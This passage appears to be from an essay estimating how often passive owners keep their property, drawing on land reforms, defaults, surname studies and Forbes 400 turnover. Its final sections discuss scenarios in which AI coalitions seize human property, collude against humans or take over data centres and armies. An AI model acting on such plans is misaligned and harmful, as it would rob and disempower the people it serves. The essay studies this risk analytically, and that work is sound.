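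The survey could only reach families with grandchildren living in China. It missed landlords who died without children and those who fled to Taiwan or Hong Kong, so it describes the recovery of the families that remained.

This recovery did not restore the landlords' title to their land. Chinese villages own their farmland collectively, so a landlord's grandson could not have bought back the family's fields however much he earned. He prospered because he had a better salary than his neighbours, whereas his grandfather had lived on rent. An observer who met only the grandson might take the family as proof that property survives revolutions, even though the family lost its property within a few years.

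### Surnames over centuries

Family records rarely cover more than a few generations, so economists have used surnames to look further back. In *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, Barone and Mocetti (2020) matched people from a 1427 tax survey of everyone living in Florence to Florentine taxpayers with the same surnames in 2011.

The estimated elasticity of earnings was about 0.04, meaning that a 1 per cent difference between ancestors' earnings went with a difference of about 0.04 per cent between their descendants'. If one family's ancestors earned ten times as much as another's, its modern namesakes would be expected to earn about 10 per cent more (10⁰·⁰⁴ ≈ 1.10). This advantage is small, but it has lasted for around 20 generations. If status had faded at a constant rate, each generation would have kept about 85 per cent of the previous one's relative position.

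The link was stronger for real wealth, which might suggest that some families kept their houses. Work also seems to have played a part. VoxEU's *What's your (sur)name?* reports that modern Florentines are more likely to be lawyers, bankers, doctors, pharmacists or goldsmiths if people with their surname often did the same work in 1427.

Clark and Cummins (2015) had better records for a shorter period. In *Intergenerational wealth mobility in England, 1858-2012*, they used the wealth at death of 18,869 people with rare surnames, which are more likely to belong to a single family, and found that wealth was still correlated between relatives five generations apart. An earlier version, *Intergenerational mobility in England, 1858-2012*, put the elasticity at 0.70 to 0.75 per generation. Most studies that compare fathers directly with sons find much lower figures, and Ager and colleagues give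 a range of 0.27 to 0.37.

Clark and Cummins explain the gap by supposing that each family has an underlying status that changes slowly, while the wealth of any one member also depends on luck. Averaging over everyone with the same surname removes most of the effect of luck. Florencia Torche and Alejandro Corvalan have objected that such averages measure persistence between groups, which can be much higher than persistence from parent to child.

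Even if the high estimate is right, little of an original fortune would remain after five generations. If a family started with ten times the average wealth, an elasticity of 0.70 to 0.75 would imply that its descendants would be expected to have about 1.5 to 1.7 times the average by then. At 0.37, they would be less than 2 per cent above the average. Wealth can therefore be correlated across five generations even if families lose nearly all of their ancestors' advantage.

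### Who is missing from a surname study

The Local (2016) reports that some 900 of the surnames recorded in 1427 still exist in Florence. The others disappeared from the city because the family moved away or a generation had no sons. A sample of the surviving names therefore omits families whose names had already disappeared, as does the antiquarian's list of landed families.

Whether emigration from Florence distorts the result depends on which families left. In an invented example, half of 100 rich families and a fifth of 100 poor families from 1427 have comfortable descendants today, a gap of 30 percentage points. If half of the ruined rich families left Florence and all the poor ones stayed, a researcher would find comfortable descendants in 50 of the 75 remaining rich families, or 67 per cent, and would put the gap at 47 points. If the families that stayed poor had left at the same rate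 as the ruined ones, the gap would be 33 points, close to the true figure.

Barone and Mocetti tested whether the uneven survival of families could explain their results and concluded that it could not. Because people who share a surname need not be related, they also checked whether the link was tighter for surnames typical of Florence and whether it vanished when they reassigned surnames at random. These checks make false matches less likely, but nobody can recover the incomes of families that left no trace.

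Clark and Cummins had less of a problem because they could classify surnames as rich or poor from nineteenth-century deaths and then follow each name forward. They still lost track of families without sons, and a daughter's inheritance usually continued under her husband's name. Freschi (2024) studied the descendants of foundlings, who were surprisingly mobile but still had lower incomes than a comparison group in 2005. Foundlings had no family property to lose, so a lack of inherited property can't fully explain why disadvantage lasted.

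### How fortunes shrink without a seizure

In *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth* (2015), a reply to Piketty, Arnott, Bernstein and Wu argue that once someone has built a great fortune, the family will "get relentlessly and inevitably poorer". Their evidence is the rapid turnover in the Forbes 400, a yearly list of the richest Americans that began in 1982. They estimate that first-generation earnings make up roughly half of the wealth on the list at any time.

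Other counts also show high turnover. McBride, in *Thomas Piketty's False Depiction of Wealth in America*, found that 327 of the 400 people listed in 1987 had since dropped off. Zheng (2021) cites research in which about 10 per cent of members leave each year, yet 20 per cent of the 1982 list still had family on it in 2018. At a constant 10 per cent a year, only about 2 per cent would have lasted those 36 years. Part of the difference arises because the 20 per cent includes relatives and because some people return after dropping out. The rest is probably because people who only just qualify can easily fall off, while the very richest seldom do.

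The 1982 list is a proper starting cohort, but staying on it was much harder than keeping one's property. Entry took about $75 million in 1982 and $2.1 billion in 2018. To stay on the list, a family at the bottom needed its fortune to grow by 9.7 per cent a year after taxes and spending. If its fortune had only kept pace with inflation, the family would have had about $195 million in 2018 and would have left the list long before, without losing anything in real terms.

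Arnott and colleagues ask where the hyper-wealthy Astors, Vanderbilts and Carnegies are now. Andrew Carnegie gave most of his money away, so his heirs' absence from the Forbes 400 is weak evidence of how fortunes decay. In *The enduring importance of family wealth*, Korom, Lutter and Beckert (2017) used the Forbes 400 lists from 1982 to 2013 to argue that inheritance still matters a great deal among the richest Americans.

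Division among heirs can shrink each person's fortune even while the total grows. Suppose a couple has $100 million, which earns 5 per cent a year after inflation. The family loses 1.5 per cent a year to taxes and fees and spends 3 per cent, so the fortune grows by 0.5 per cent. If every generation lasts 30 years and each couple has three children, after 90 years the family owns $157 million, but each of its 27 heirs has only $5.8 million, even though no one has taken any of the family's property. If the heirs in every generation had married people as rich as themselves, each couple would have about $46 million, which helps explain why rich families care so much about marriage.

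Poor investment accounts for the rest of the decline. Many people reach the Forbes list because they own a large part of one successful company, and a family that keeps all its money there can lose its fortune as quickly as it made it. Selling the shares and buying a broad fund would protect the heirs from this, but they would give up the chance of extraordinary gains like those that made the founder rich.

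### Recovery when work has no value

The families that recovered in Georgia and China could still sell their labor after they lost their property. Copelan's employer needed a clerk, and Chinese firms needed educated staff. Connections helped people get these jobs, but the jobs existed because human work was worth paying for.

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses an argument that if AI did all the work, including starting companies, everyone's capital would grow at the same rate and people without any could never catch up. The post treats this mainly as a problem of inequality, and suggests that taxes or very large families might still break up the biggest fortunes. Under the same premise, an owner who lost her capital would also have no way to earn it back.

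Suppose that every rich family has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of losing its whole fortune, and that a ruined family takes 40 years on average to grow rich again through work. After 400 years, about 83 per cent of the families will be rich, because they average 200 years rich for every 40 years poor. If ruined families can't recover, only 13 per cent will be rich. Ownership is equally insecure in both cases, and in both only 13 per cent of families will have kept their property without a break.

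Some dispossessed owners have recovered without a marketable skill. The German creditors of 1925, for example, needed only a state in which they could still sue and vote.

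## Estimating how often passive ownership survives

If a Chinese landlord's grandson is prosperous, his family may count as a success or a loss, depending on whether a study measures wealth or property. Anyone estimating a base rate for passive ownership therefore has to decide what counts as a loss before finding out what happened to the owners.

1. Choose one kind of owner and one starting date, and find a list that someone drew up at the time, such as Bateman's list of landowners or the Valor Ecclesiasticus. Everyone on the list stays in the study, whatever happens to them.
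2. Define loss. An owner can lose the title, half of the property's real value, or control over it, and each of these needs its own count.
3. Record when and how each owner lost the property. The cause might be seizure, a forced sale, default, inflation or tax.
4. Add up the years in which each owner both held the property and was under observation. An owner who still holds it when the study ends contributes all of those years and no loss.
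5. Treat voluntary sale and the extinction of a family as competing outcomes. Neither is a seizure, but each ends the owner's years at risk, because a government can't confiscate land from someone who has already sold it.

The hazard is losses divided by the total number of owner-years. If it stays constant, the share of owners who still hold their property after *t* years is exp(−hazard × *t*). At low rates this is almost the same as the (1 − *h*)ᵗ used for the 1,000 invented fortunes. If Clemenson's 500 English families lost their land at a steady rate, they held it for about 36,000 years in total. Since 250 of them lost all of it, the hazard would be 0.7 per cent a year.

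Clemenson's figure combines sales with every other way of losing land. Suppose that each year 0.5 per cent of owners lose their land to the government, 1 per cent sell it and 0.5 per cent die without heirs. After a century the government will have taken land from only 22 per cent of the original owners, because many of the others sold or died out first. An owner who never sells and always has an heir has a 39 per cent chance of losing the land to the government over the same period.

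The lower figure describes what happened to old families. The higher one is more useful to someone who plans to live off her property indefinitely, but it rests on the assumption that owners who sold were in no more danger than those who didn't. When landlords sold because they feared something worse, as many did in Ireland, the higher figure makes land look safer than it was.

If the hazard changes as a holding ages, a researcher can use the Kaplan–Meier estimate instead:

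S(*t*) = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × …

Each age up to *t* at which somebody lost property has its own bracket, where *d* is the number of losses at that age and *n* is the number of owners under observation just before it. Delayed entry means that an owner counts towards *n* only from the age at which she first appears in the records.

Suppose a researcher has followed 40 estates since their foundation, and 10 of them fail at age 50. A survey then adds 60 estates that are already 100 years old. Of the 90 now under observation, 9 fail at age 120. The estimated share that lasts beyond 120 years is (1 − 10/40) × (1 − 9/90), or 67.5 per cent. If the researcher treated all 100 estates as if she had followed them from the start, she would report 81 per cent.

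### Counting countries instead of owners

These formulas give far too much certainty if they assume that owners' losses are independent, since one revolution can hit every owner at once. The error is easiest to see in a record with no losses. If an event has a yearly rate of *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent years is exp(−*r* × *n*), which falls to 5 per cent when *r* × *n* is about 3. The highest yearly rate consistent with an unbroken record, at 95 per cent confidence, is therefore about 3/*n*.

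The record of India's princely states after 1858 covers one protector, the British, for 89 years. If the British had annexed no state in that time, the record would still be consistent with an annexation risk of up to 3.4 per cent a year. Treating the states' 49,000 combined years of rule as independent observations would wrongly put the risk below 0.006 per cent a year.

If no government in a country has seized private property on a large scale for a century, that record provides only about 100 country-years of evidence, even if the country had millions of owners. The record is still consistent with a yearly rate of about 3 per cent, which would mean a 95 per cent chance of a mass seizure in the next hundred years. Such a high rate may be unlikely for other reasons, but one country's record can't rule it out.

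Adding more countries improves the estimate. In an invented panel with 15 mass seizures in 3,000 country-years, the rate is 0.5 per cent a year, which means a 39 per cent chance of at least one seizure in a century. Because there are so few events, the 95 per cent range is wide, from about 0.3 to 0.8 per cent a year, or from 24 to 56 per cent over a century.

Countries aren't fully independent observations either. One army can impose the same policy on a whole region, as the Soviet army did in Eastern Europe after 1945. If 8 of the 15 seizures in the invented panel resulted from a single conquest, the standard error of the count would rise from about 4 to more than 8. The best estimate would still be 0.5 per cent a year, but it would be much less certain.

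A researcher also has to define a mass seizure in advance. One workable definition would be a government taking at least half of some class of private property within ten years without full compensation. This would include Japan's land reform but not Britain's death duties.

### Land reforms since 1900

Several datasets cover mass seizures of land, but none covers every kind of property. The political scientist Michael Albertus (2015), in *Latin America in Comparative Perspective*, counted 54 episodes of redistributive land reform in 45 countries outside Latin America since 1900. Including Latin America, more than a third of the world's countries had at least one. If every country had existed for a full century, that share would imply a rate of about 0.4 per cent a year (1 − exp(−0.4) ≈ 1/3). Many countries are much younger, so the true rate was probably higher.

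*On the Political Economy of Land Reform* (Davies, Mehlum and colleagues, 2022) cites Albertus's estimate that governments expropriated and redistributed 128 million hectares in Latin America between 1930 and 2008. That is more than 70 times the area Japan's government bought. The estimate doesn't show how many owners lost land or how much they kept.

Estimating a hazard also requires a count of the years without a reform. Bagnall's doctoral thesis, *Land Reform and Political Change in the Postcolonial World* (2025), provides one for 101 former colonies in Asia, Africa and Latin America between 1945 and 2020. It records 123 land reforms in 6,170 country-years, or 2.0 per cent a year, and 83 of the countries had at least one. Excluding the 1,497 country-years in which a reform was already under way would raise the rate to 2.6 per cent.

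Some of these reforms relied on voluntary sales. Bagnall classes 37 of the 123 as state-oriented, a rate of 0.6 per cent a year. That label generally means that the state kept control of the land and decided who could use it, so it does not reliably show whether the old owners had a choice. For example, Bagnall counts Peru's 1969 reform and those of South Korea and Taiwan as market-oriented, although in all three the government forced landlords to give up land. The rate of forced takings in these countries was therefore probably somewhere between 0.6 and 2.0 per cent a year.

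Bagnall's sample also leaves out some of the largest seizures. It omits Japan because it was never a colony, China because no power fully colonised it, and Mexico because its reform began before 1945. Of the 37 state-oriented reforms, 23 began in the 1960s and 1970s and only 4 since 2000, so an average rate over the whole period is too low for the decades after independence and too high for recent years.

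Definitions matter just as much in other datasets. *The political economy of land reform enactments* (Bhattacharya, Mitra and Ulubasoglu, 2019) lists 372 major enactments in 165 countries between 1900 and 2010, a rate of at least 2.0 per cent per country per year. It finds that reforms to help the poor are more likely after a transition to democracy, whereas Albertus's *Autocracy and Redistribution* finds that land redistribution is more common under dictatorship. The findings may differ partly because Bhattacharya and colleagues include reforms with several other motives.

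People who receive land in a reform can later lose it too, so a study of ownership should add them as a new cohort from the date they received it. Mitra, Shifa and colleagues (2026), in *Redistributive Land Reforms, Agricultural Productivity, and Structural Change*, find that redistribution reduced farm output per hectare, and reduced it more when governments redistributed land repeatedly. If they are right, Japan was unusual, because output there hardly fell.

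### Foreign investors, lenders and shareholders

Stephen Kobrin counted expropriations of foreign companies in developing countries for 1960 to 1979, Michael Minor for 1980 to 1992 and Chris Hajzler for 1993 to 2004. *Sovereign Theft* (Tomz and Wright, 2008) combines these lists, adds earlier cases back to 1929 and compares the expropriations with government defaults. It counts nationalisations, coerced sales, takeovers of control and forced changes to contracts, whether or not the government paid compensation, so some of its cases are not expropriation in the strict sense.

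Kobrin counted acts, each covering any number of firms forced out of one industry in one country in one year, so taking fifty mines at once counts the same as taking one. The acts were also concentrated, with 28 governments responsible for 374 of the 598 in developing countries between 1960 and 1985.

Tomz and Wright sort 162 countries by whether they expropriated or defaulted between 1929 and 2004, and 74 expropriated some foreign investment. They list China, Poland, Romania and Czechoslovakia among the countries that never expropriated, though communist governments there nationalised foreign firms after the Second World War. Tomz and Wright call their database preliminary, but the gap is serious because it leaves out some of the century's most complete seizures. They also count a country as having foreign investment to expropriate only if Americans had invested there directly.

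Researchers also cannot easily weight the events by size. According to *Nationalizations and Expropriations of U.S. Direct Private Foreign Investment*, a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors, it was "virtually impossible" to get complete figures for the value of American investors' losses.

Foreign investors, like passive owners, have no vote where their property is. But many also manage the business, which gives them some protection. Tomz and Wright explain that a government gains less from seizing a project that needs a steady supply of parts or managers from the investor's company. If local workers can run the project alone, the government can keep the future profits. A passive owner has no parts or managers to withhold, so the rate of seizure for foreign investors may understate her risk.

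The data on loans to governments go back further. Tomz and Wright (2013), in *Empirical Research on Sovereign Debt and Default*, found 248 defaults since 1820 in a database of 17,202 country-years. Countries had foreign debt in 83 per cent of those country-years, so borrowers defaulted at a rate of 1.7 per cent a year. The rate was 3.8 per cent between 1980 and 2012 among countries that had defaulted at least once.

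Other researchers get a default rate of 13 per cent a year because they count many restructurings separately. For Mexico's trouble in the 1980s, they count 23 defaults, while Tomz and Wright count one. Tomz and Wright suggest using the share of time that borrowers spend in default, which is 18 per cent and depends less on how defaults are counted. Lenders typically recover more than half of their money, so a default is a much smaller loss than a land seizure.

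Tomz and Wright found that sovereign defaults peaked in the 1930s and 1980s and expropriations in the 1970s. In *Sovereign defaults and expropriations*, Eden, Kraay and Qian (2012) found that in developing countries since the 1970s, the two tend to happen in the same countries over the long run but are uncorrelated in the short run. This timing counts against Assadi's argument that an attack on one group's property would wreck trust everywhere. If it did, a government that had already expropriated foreign companies would have little left to lose by defaulting as well, and the two should usually come together.

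This suggests that a government can often rob one kind of investor without losing the others. Tomz and Wright mention another possible reason for the timing. Foreigners held relatively more direct investment in the 1970s and more loans in the 1980s, so governments may have taken whichever was more plentiful.

Shares held by a country's own citizens are closer to what most modern rentiers own, and they have the fewest recorded events. Of the 23 stock markets with histories from 1900, only Russia's and China's had total losses. That makes 2 events in about 2,700 market-years, or 0.07 per cent a year. Adding Bucharest and Cairo would nearly double the rate to 0.14 per cent, but choosing two known failures biases the estimate. A fair revision would include every exchange open in 1900.

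| Event | Coverage | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| First land redistribution (Albertus) | All countries since 1900 | At least 0.4% |
| Any land reform (Bhattacharya and colleagues) | 165 countries, 1900–2010 | At least 2.0% |
| Any land reform (Bagnall) | 101 former colonies, 1945–2020 | 2.0% |
| State-oriented land reform (Bagnall) | 101 former colonies, 1945–2020 | 0.6% |
| Default on foreign private lenders (Tomz and Wright) | 176 states since 1820 | 1.7% |
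| Total loss of a stock market | 23 markets since 1900 | 0.07% |

The highest of these rates is almost thirty times the lowest, so an argument about secure ownership depends heavily on which kind of property it uses as the reference class, the set of past cases similar enough to the present one to predict it. The rates are also for countries or markets, not individual owners. If a country had a 0.6 per cent chance of land reform each year, and the reform took the property of half the landlords, the average landlord's yearly risk would be 0.3 per cent.

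### The historical cohorts compared

The cohorts from earlier centuries are much less systematic, but they show more about who the owners were and what they received.

| Cohort and start | Protector | Share kept | Main form of loss | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish lenders in England, 1241 | King, who turned on them | None by 1290 | Heavy taxes, then expulsion | None |
| English monasteries, 1535 | King, who turned on them | 0 of 650 by 1540 | Seizure | Pensions for many monks and nuns |
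| Oxford and Cambridge colleges, 1535 | King and friends at court | 24 of 27 by 1550 | Merger or refounding | Property passed to new colleges |
| Ottoman estates targeted, 1750–1839 | Sultan, who targeted them | 21% untouched, 20% after a payment | Confiscation | None |
| Southern slaveholders, 1860 | Southern governments, defeated in war | None of their claims to people | Emancipation | None, except in Washington, D.C. |
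| English estates, 1880 | Parliament, where their influence shrank | About 50% kept some land by the late 1970s | Sale, often after debt or tax | Sale price |
| German lenders, 1913 | German courts and parliament | 12.5–25% of face value after 1925 | Inflation | None beyond the restored share |
| French holders of Russian bonds, 1918 | France, which had no power in Moscow | None | Repudiation | About 1%, in the 1990s |
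| Japanese landlords, 1945 | Parliament, overruled by an occupying army | About a fifth of rented land by 1950 | Compulsory purchase | A few weeks' rent, at 1950 prices |
| British government bondholders, 1945 | British state, which was also the borrower | Title, and 54% of real value by 1980 | Inflation and capped interest | None |
| Chinese landlords, late 1940s | None after the Communists took over | Almost none | Seizure, often with killing | None |
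| Indian princes, 1947 | None after Britain left | No states by 1950, private property unknown | Merger under pressure | Pensions for about half, until 1971 |

(The British bondholders' figure assumes that they reinvested all their interest.)

The shares are not strictly comparable, because some count owners and others count institutions, land or real value. The Ottoman row isn't a cohort, since it covers only attempted confiscations.

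Even so, the contrast is large. English Jews, monasteries, slaveholders, Chinese and Japanese landlords and Indian princes had lost a protector or faced one who had turned on them, and each group lost most or all of the property at stake. Most of the English colleges and about half of the landed families kept at least some of their property under governments that never attacked them as a class. But protecting title did not guarantee that property would keep its value, as the German lenders found.

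The six groups that fared worst are in the table because historians write about great seizures, so they are not a random sample. Even in a random sample of groups that lost a protector, six losses out of six would show only that, with 95 per cent confidence, more than about 61 per cent of such groups lose most of their property.

Passive ownership has also sometimes survived conquest. Germany conquered Belgium, Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Norway in 1940, and all five countries' stock markets are among the 21 that never had a total loss. Most shareholders there kept their shares after the governments that protected them had fallen. Jewish shareholders generally did not, because the occupiers and the authorities working with them singled them out for robbery. The same distinction helps explain why the Indian princes lost their pensions but kept their palaces.

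Lenders to foreign governments may be another exception. Tomz and Wright report Tomz's finding that creditor governments generally neither used nor threatened force on behalf of bondholders. He argues that even the 1902 blockade of Venezuela was about claims other than the bondholders'. Other scholars disagree, but if Tomz is right, these lenders earned good returns for two centuries without an armed protector.

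"Usually expropriated" therefore fairly describes the owners in this table whom a hostile power both controlled and singled out. The evidence does not establish it for everyone who lost a powerful protector, and it is wrong for English landowners, who lost their political dominance but mostly gave up land by selling it. The phrase also leaves out large differences in compensation, such as that between Irish and Japanese landlords.

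### Identifying protectors before the loss

A deeper problem with the comparison is that historians often infer that owners lost their protector from the fact that they lost their property. Henry VIII protected the monasteries until he dissolved them, so saying that they fell because they had lost his protection comes close to saying that he took their land because he took it. Anyone who classifies cases this way will find that unprotected owners always lose their property, because owners who kept theirs will be classified as protected.

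A better study would assess an owner's protection in each year using only events from before that year's losses, such as a patron's death, an election, an invasion or the end of a treaty. One researcher would code those events without knowing what happened to the property, and another would record the losses.

Albertus comes closest to this. In *A Cross-National Analysis of Land Reform in Latin America* (2015), he tests whether land redistribution follows a split between rulers and large landowners, in which the landowners have little or no place in the ruling coalition. He argues that a split is necessary but not sufficient, because a ruler who wants to take land may still fail if the legislature withholds money, the courts object or officials sympathise with the landowners. Similar obstacles saved the Indian princes' pensions in 1970.

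Albertus found that more than 80 per cent of the land redistributions outside Latin America came when rulers had split from landowners and faced weak institutional limits. That figure doesn't measure how often landowners in that position lost their land, which depends on how often those conditions arose. About 44 of the 54 redistributions fit the pattern. If the conditions arose 88 times, they led to redistribution half the time, but if they arose 440 times, they did so only a tenth of the time. Albertus warns that counting only the reforms could mislead, so he also ran a global statistical analysis, which supports his theory.

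Causation could still run the other way, since a ruler who already plans to take land may first push landowners out of the government. It therefore helps to know why a ruler and landowners split. Albertus's *Autocracy and Redistribution* lists foreign occupation, ethnic differences, a diversifying economy and rulers' efforts to gain independence among the origins of such splits. A researcher can date an occupation without looking at what happened to the land.

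The same rule excludes the monasteries and the English Jews from the historical cases, because the main sign that they had lost the king's protection is that he attacked them. Japan and India still count, because Japan surrendered fourteen months before its land law took effect and Britain's guarantee to the princes ended on a known day. The rule also includes Wolsey's two colleges, one of which survived his fall, and the five stock markets under German occupation, where most shareholders kept their shares.

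## Whether past rates apply to human owners in an AI economy

Everyone who took property in the historical cases needed human workers. Henry VIII needed tenants to farm the monasteries' land, and Germany needed French workers to run the factories of occupied France. If machines did all the work, whoever took property from humans might not need human workers.

This makes it hard to choose a reference class. Hanson compares future humans to retirees, whose savings are rarely stolen by the young. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* uses Millidge's comparison with an aristocracy to describe a peaceful transition in which humans and AIs share power. But about half of the English landed families in Clemenson's survey lost all their land within a century.

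### The fear of being next

Assadi argues that idle humans could keep their property because AIs would fear that others would rob them too. If a coalition of AIs took everything humans owned, every other AI with property under the same law would wonder whether its own group was next. AIs would then work and invest less, leaving less for even the coalition to buy. Assadi describes secure property as a focal point, an arrangement that people keep to because each expects the others to. He thinks it could hold even if AIs felt no affection for humans, could easily defeat them and bought nothing from them.

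AIs would not need a human instinct for ownership either. Assadi points out that many hunter-gatherers accept very little private property and mock, shun or even kill skilled hunters who refuse to share. This suggests that modern property law rests on something other than instinct.

Filan objected that AIs could rob only those who do nothing useful, so an AI that still had a job would know it was safe.

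Those who seized property in the past made similar distinctions between what they would take and what they would leave, and some of these distinctions lasted. The one between small and large English monasteries lasted only four years, but the one between monasteries and university colleges lasted much longer. Ottoman sultans stopped distinguishing between an official's earnings and his own wealth, whereas Japan's land reform never spread to factories and shops. An AI that studied this record could not be confident that such a distinction would protect it, but it would have no reason to think that every seizure spreads to other kinds of property.

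### AIs that go out of date

Assadi's main reply to Filan was that AIs become obsolete. An AI with a job today will eventually lose it to a better model and, like the humans, have savings but no work. If it had helped rob the humans because they were useless, it would have helped establish a rule that let others rob it.

This reply holds only if AI progress continues after humans fall behind. Filan found that plausible, though he thought improvements might run out in the very long term. Assadi answered that AIs could go out of date even then, because fashions and ways of organising companies would keep changing. He also suggested that AIs might want to work for a while and then retire, but he did not rely on this. Filan noted that developers would rather build AIs without such a wish.

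Old AIs would have less to fear if upgrades kept them useful forever. Assadi asked why upgrades could not also keep humans useful. Filan expected AIs to be much easier to upgrade because developers can design them for it, whereas the human brain did not evolve to be upgraded.

How much humans own also affects how tempting it is to seize their property. Suppose they own half of everything and a coalition of AIs could take it at no cost. If the coalition cared only about its expected wealth, it would hold back only if the precedent created at least a 50 per cent chance of losing everything later. If humans owned only 5 per cent, a 5 per cent chance would be enough. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property, so humans could become safer from seizure as their share shrinks. But AIs might think that taking so little sets no precedent.

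Some AIs may never fear obsolescence. Filan imagined a group of these doing 60 per cent of the work, weaker AIs doing 40 per cent and humans doing none. Assadi thought that if the strong group robbed the humans, the weaker AIs might strike or demand higher pay. Filan replied that the strong group could seize the weaker AIs' computers and run more copies of itself on them, and that this makes conquest more tempting for AIs than for humans. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could wreck the computers first. He added that small models might always be the best choice for simple, repetitive jobs, so the winners would just have to build more of them. Neither claimed to know how easy it would be to destroy a valuable data centre in the future.

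Filan also worried that if one AI seized property, the others would have less reason to hold back. Even if each AI had only a 0.5 per cent chance of starting, the chance that at least one of 100 AIs acting independently would do so is 39 per cent. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" and suggested that AIs might police one another to protect the system.

### Law without kindness

The law could restrain even AIs that cared nothing for humans. Without law, the strongest coalition can rob everyone else. Under law, a very large group commits to siding with the victim, so a robber faces the combined strength of all the others. To overturn this arrangement, he would have to persuade a majority to change sides at about the same time. Anyone he approached would have good reason to report him, because joining a failed plot brings punishment, and the risk of a report would grow with each person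 he approached.

On this account, humans could be safe among much stronger AIs if power were spread across many of them. If three AIs together were as powerful as everyone else combined, they could agree to rob the rest far more easily than millions could.

A clear boundary between the victims and everyone else would make a robbery easier to organise. AIs might expect one another to join an attack on humans without discussing it. They might also see humans as a special case, with no obvious group to rob afterwards, so none of them would fear being next. Filan's line between useful and useless owners is dangerous because nearly all humans would be on the same side of it. The boundary would be less clear if some AIs had retired, some humans had upgraded themselves and the same courts served all of them. Assadi argues that denying AIs rights would make the boundary clearer, and cites slave revolts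 as a warning. In 1804 Jean-Jacques Dessalines, Haiti's first emperor, ordered the killing of the French who remained there.

Evidence of how well the law protects owners without the help of kindness is hard to find, because most people don't want to take their grandparents' property. A better test is how the law treats people whom many others would willingly rob. The example of Jewish shareholders in occupied Europe is discouraging, because the authorities robbed them while the law went on protecting most other owners.

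As another test, Filan pointed out that humans kill pigs, although they could spare them in the hope that future AIs would follow the example and spare humans. Assadi replied that animals don't follow a rule against killing either, and that most people have never imagined that a later AI might judge them by such a precedent, whereas AIs would know from the start that better AIs were coming. He also relied on Katja Grace's argument that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't communicate with them, a barrier that would not exist between AIs and humans.

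### Gradual integration and trade

Assadi's argument depends on AIs having a stake in human law before they can do without humans. In his essay, last edited in January 2026, he expects them to have one because AI abilities are so uneven. Models that could solve mathematical olympiad problems still struggled to book a flight, so AIs and humans would have to work together for a long time, using human contracts and courts. By the time human labour was obsolete, the AIs' own wealth would depend on a legal system descended from the human one.

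Assadi makes an exception for a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve their own software and each gain speeds up the next. He gives this a 5 to 10 per cent chance. A single AI that could do everything for itself would not care whether anyone else trusted in property. He told Filan that the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement would be about 5 to 10 per cent even if people followed his advice, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. He also expects ordinary wars and revolutions to continue, and some owners to lose their property in them.

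Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who also want AIs to have property rights, disagree with him about idle humans. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they model humans and AIs as two players who can either attack or trade. A successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker and ends the game, while each exchange of goods is worth 3 to each side. Trade is therefore worth more than an attack only if it lasts at least 1,667 exchanges (3 × 1,667 = 5,001). If humans have nothing left to offer, the AIs have nothing more to gain from trade and do best by seizing human property at once. Salib and Goldstein write that in that situation, private law rights "will generate no human safety".

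They think human labour could stay valuable even if AIs were better at everything. An AI whose work was limited by a shortage of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its servers, because humans don't need chips to live. If energy were the scarce resource instead, the AI would rather do the work itself, since humans use energy too.

Salib and Goldstein's model has only two sides, so it leaves out the other AIs whose fear would protect humans in Assadi's account. It therefore doesn't refute him, but it shows how heavily his argument relies on that fear. If he is right that humans could live purely as rentiers, their safety would depend on what AIs believed about one another.

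### Comparing human owners with past ones

Four features of the historical cases help in judging which ones human owners would resemble.

| Owners | Could the takers do without them? | Who commanded force? | Did the takers rely on the same law? | Could the owners move the property? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English landowners after 1880 | Mostly | A state they helped to run | Yes | No, but they could sell it |
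| Japanese landlords, 1946 | Yes | An occupying army | No | No |
| Indian princes, for their pensions, 1971 | Yes | The Indian state | Not for the pensions | No |
| Lenders to foreign governments | Only if the government never needed to borrow again | The borrowing government | Partly, through credit markets | Partly, by selling the bonds |
| Humans, if a human-run state is the taker | Yes, after full automation | Officials, perhaps with robot armies | Yes, if officials own property | Often |
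| Humans, if AIs are the takers | Yes, after full automation | AIs | Disputed | Hardly |

Veitch argued that medieval kings robbed lenders whom they could replace, and full automation would make every human replaceable as a worker. A democratic government would still need votes, which could protect owners if most voters were owners. But Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel report that the wealthiest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of publicly traded shares, while the poorer half own 1 per cent. A government that took shares from the richest would have many voters to reward, as the reformers in Japan did.

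Officials also have to get soldiers to obey them. Trammell and Patel warn that a robotic army would follow orders even if the ruler had no popular support, which would make revolutions easier to suppress. Seizing property would also be easier, because the ruler would not need to persuade human soldiers or clerks to help. If AIs controlled the army, humans would be as powerless as the Japanese landlords were against the occupation.

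Officials in a human-run state have some reason to be careful about taking property, because the same law protects their own houses and savings. But Trammell and Patel expect full automation to weaken that restraint. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn partly to encourage hard work and new businesses, and this reason would disappear if machines did the work. They suggest that a state might then equalise income from capital without setting a precedent that threatened other personal rights, in which case a human government would be making the distinction Filan describes.

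Owners could respond by moving their capital abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and starts putting all her new investment into the one with lower taxes. Trammell and Patel calculate that at an interest rate of 5 per cent, she would have twice as much there as in the other country after about a decade. At 100 per cent, it could take less than a year. Owners could also put robot factories in places without skilled workers, and perhaps in international waters or outer space. Property outside national territory would be out of tax collectors' reach but would lose the protection of courts and police.

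Moving would help much less against AIs that ran the economy in every country. Human owners would then be replaceable, defenceless and unable to move their property out of reach, as the Japanese landlords were. Unlike the occupation authorities, which didn't depend on Japanese property law, AIs might depend on human law, so Assadi's argument about a shared legal system matters most for this comparison.

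### Calendar years and economic change

Even if the right historical rate were known, a forecaster would have to choose whether to apply it per calendar year or per unit of economic change. Suppose human owners have a 0.5 per cent chance of losing their property each calendar year. After 20 years, 90 per cent would still have it (0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.90). But the risk may depend on how much the economy has changed. If the economy changed ten times as fast as before, those 20 years would carry 200 years of risk, and only 37 per cent of owners would still have their property (0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

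| Speed of economic change | Owners remaining after 20 calendar years | Time until half have lost their property |
|---|---|---|
| As in the past | 90% | 138 years |
| Ten times faster | 37% | 14 years |
| A hundred times faster | Almost none | 17 months |

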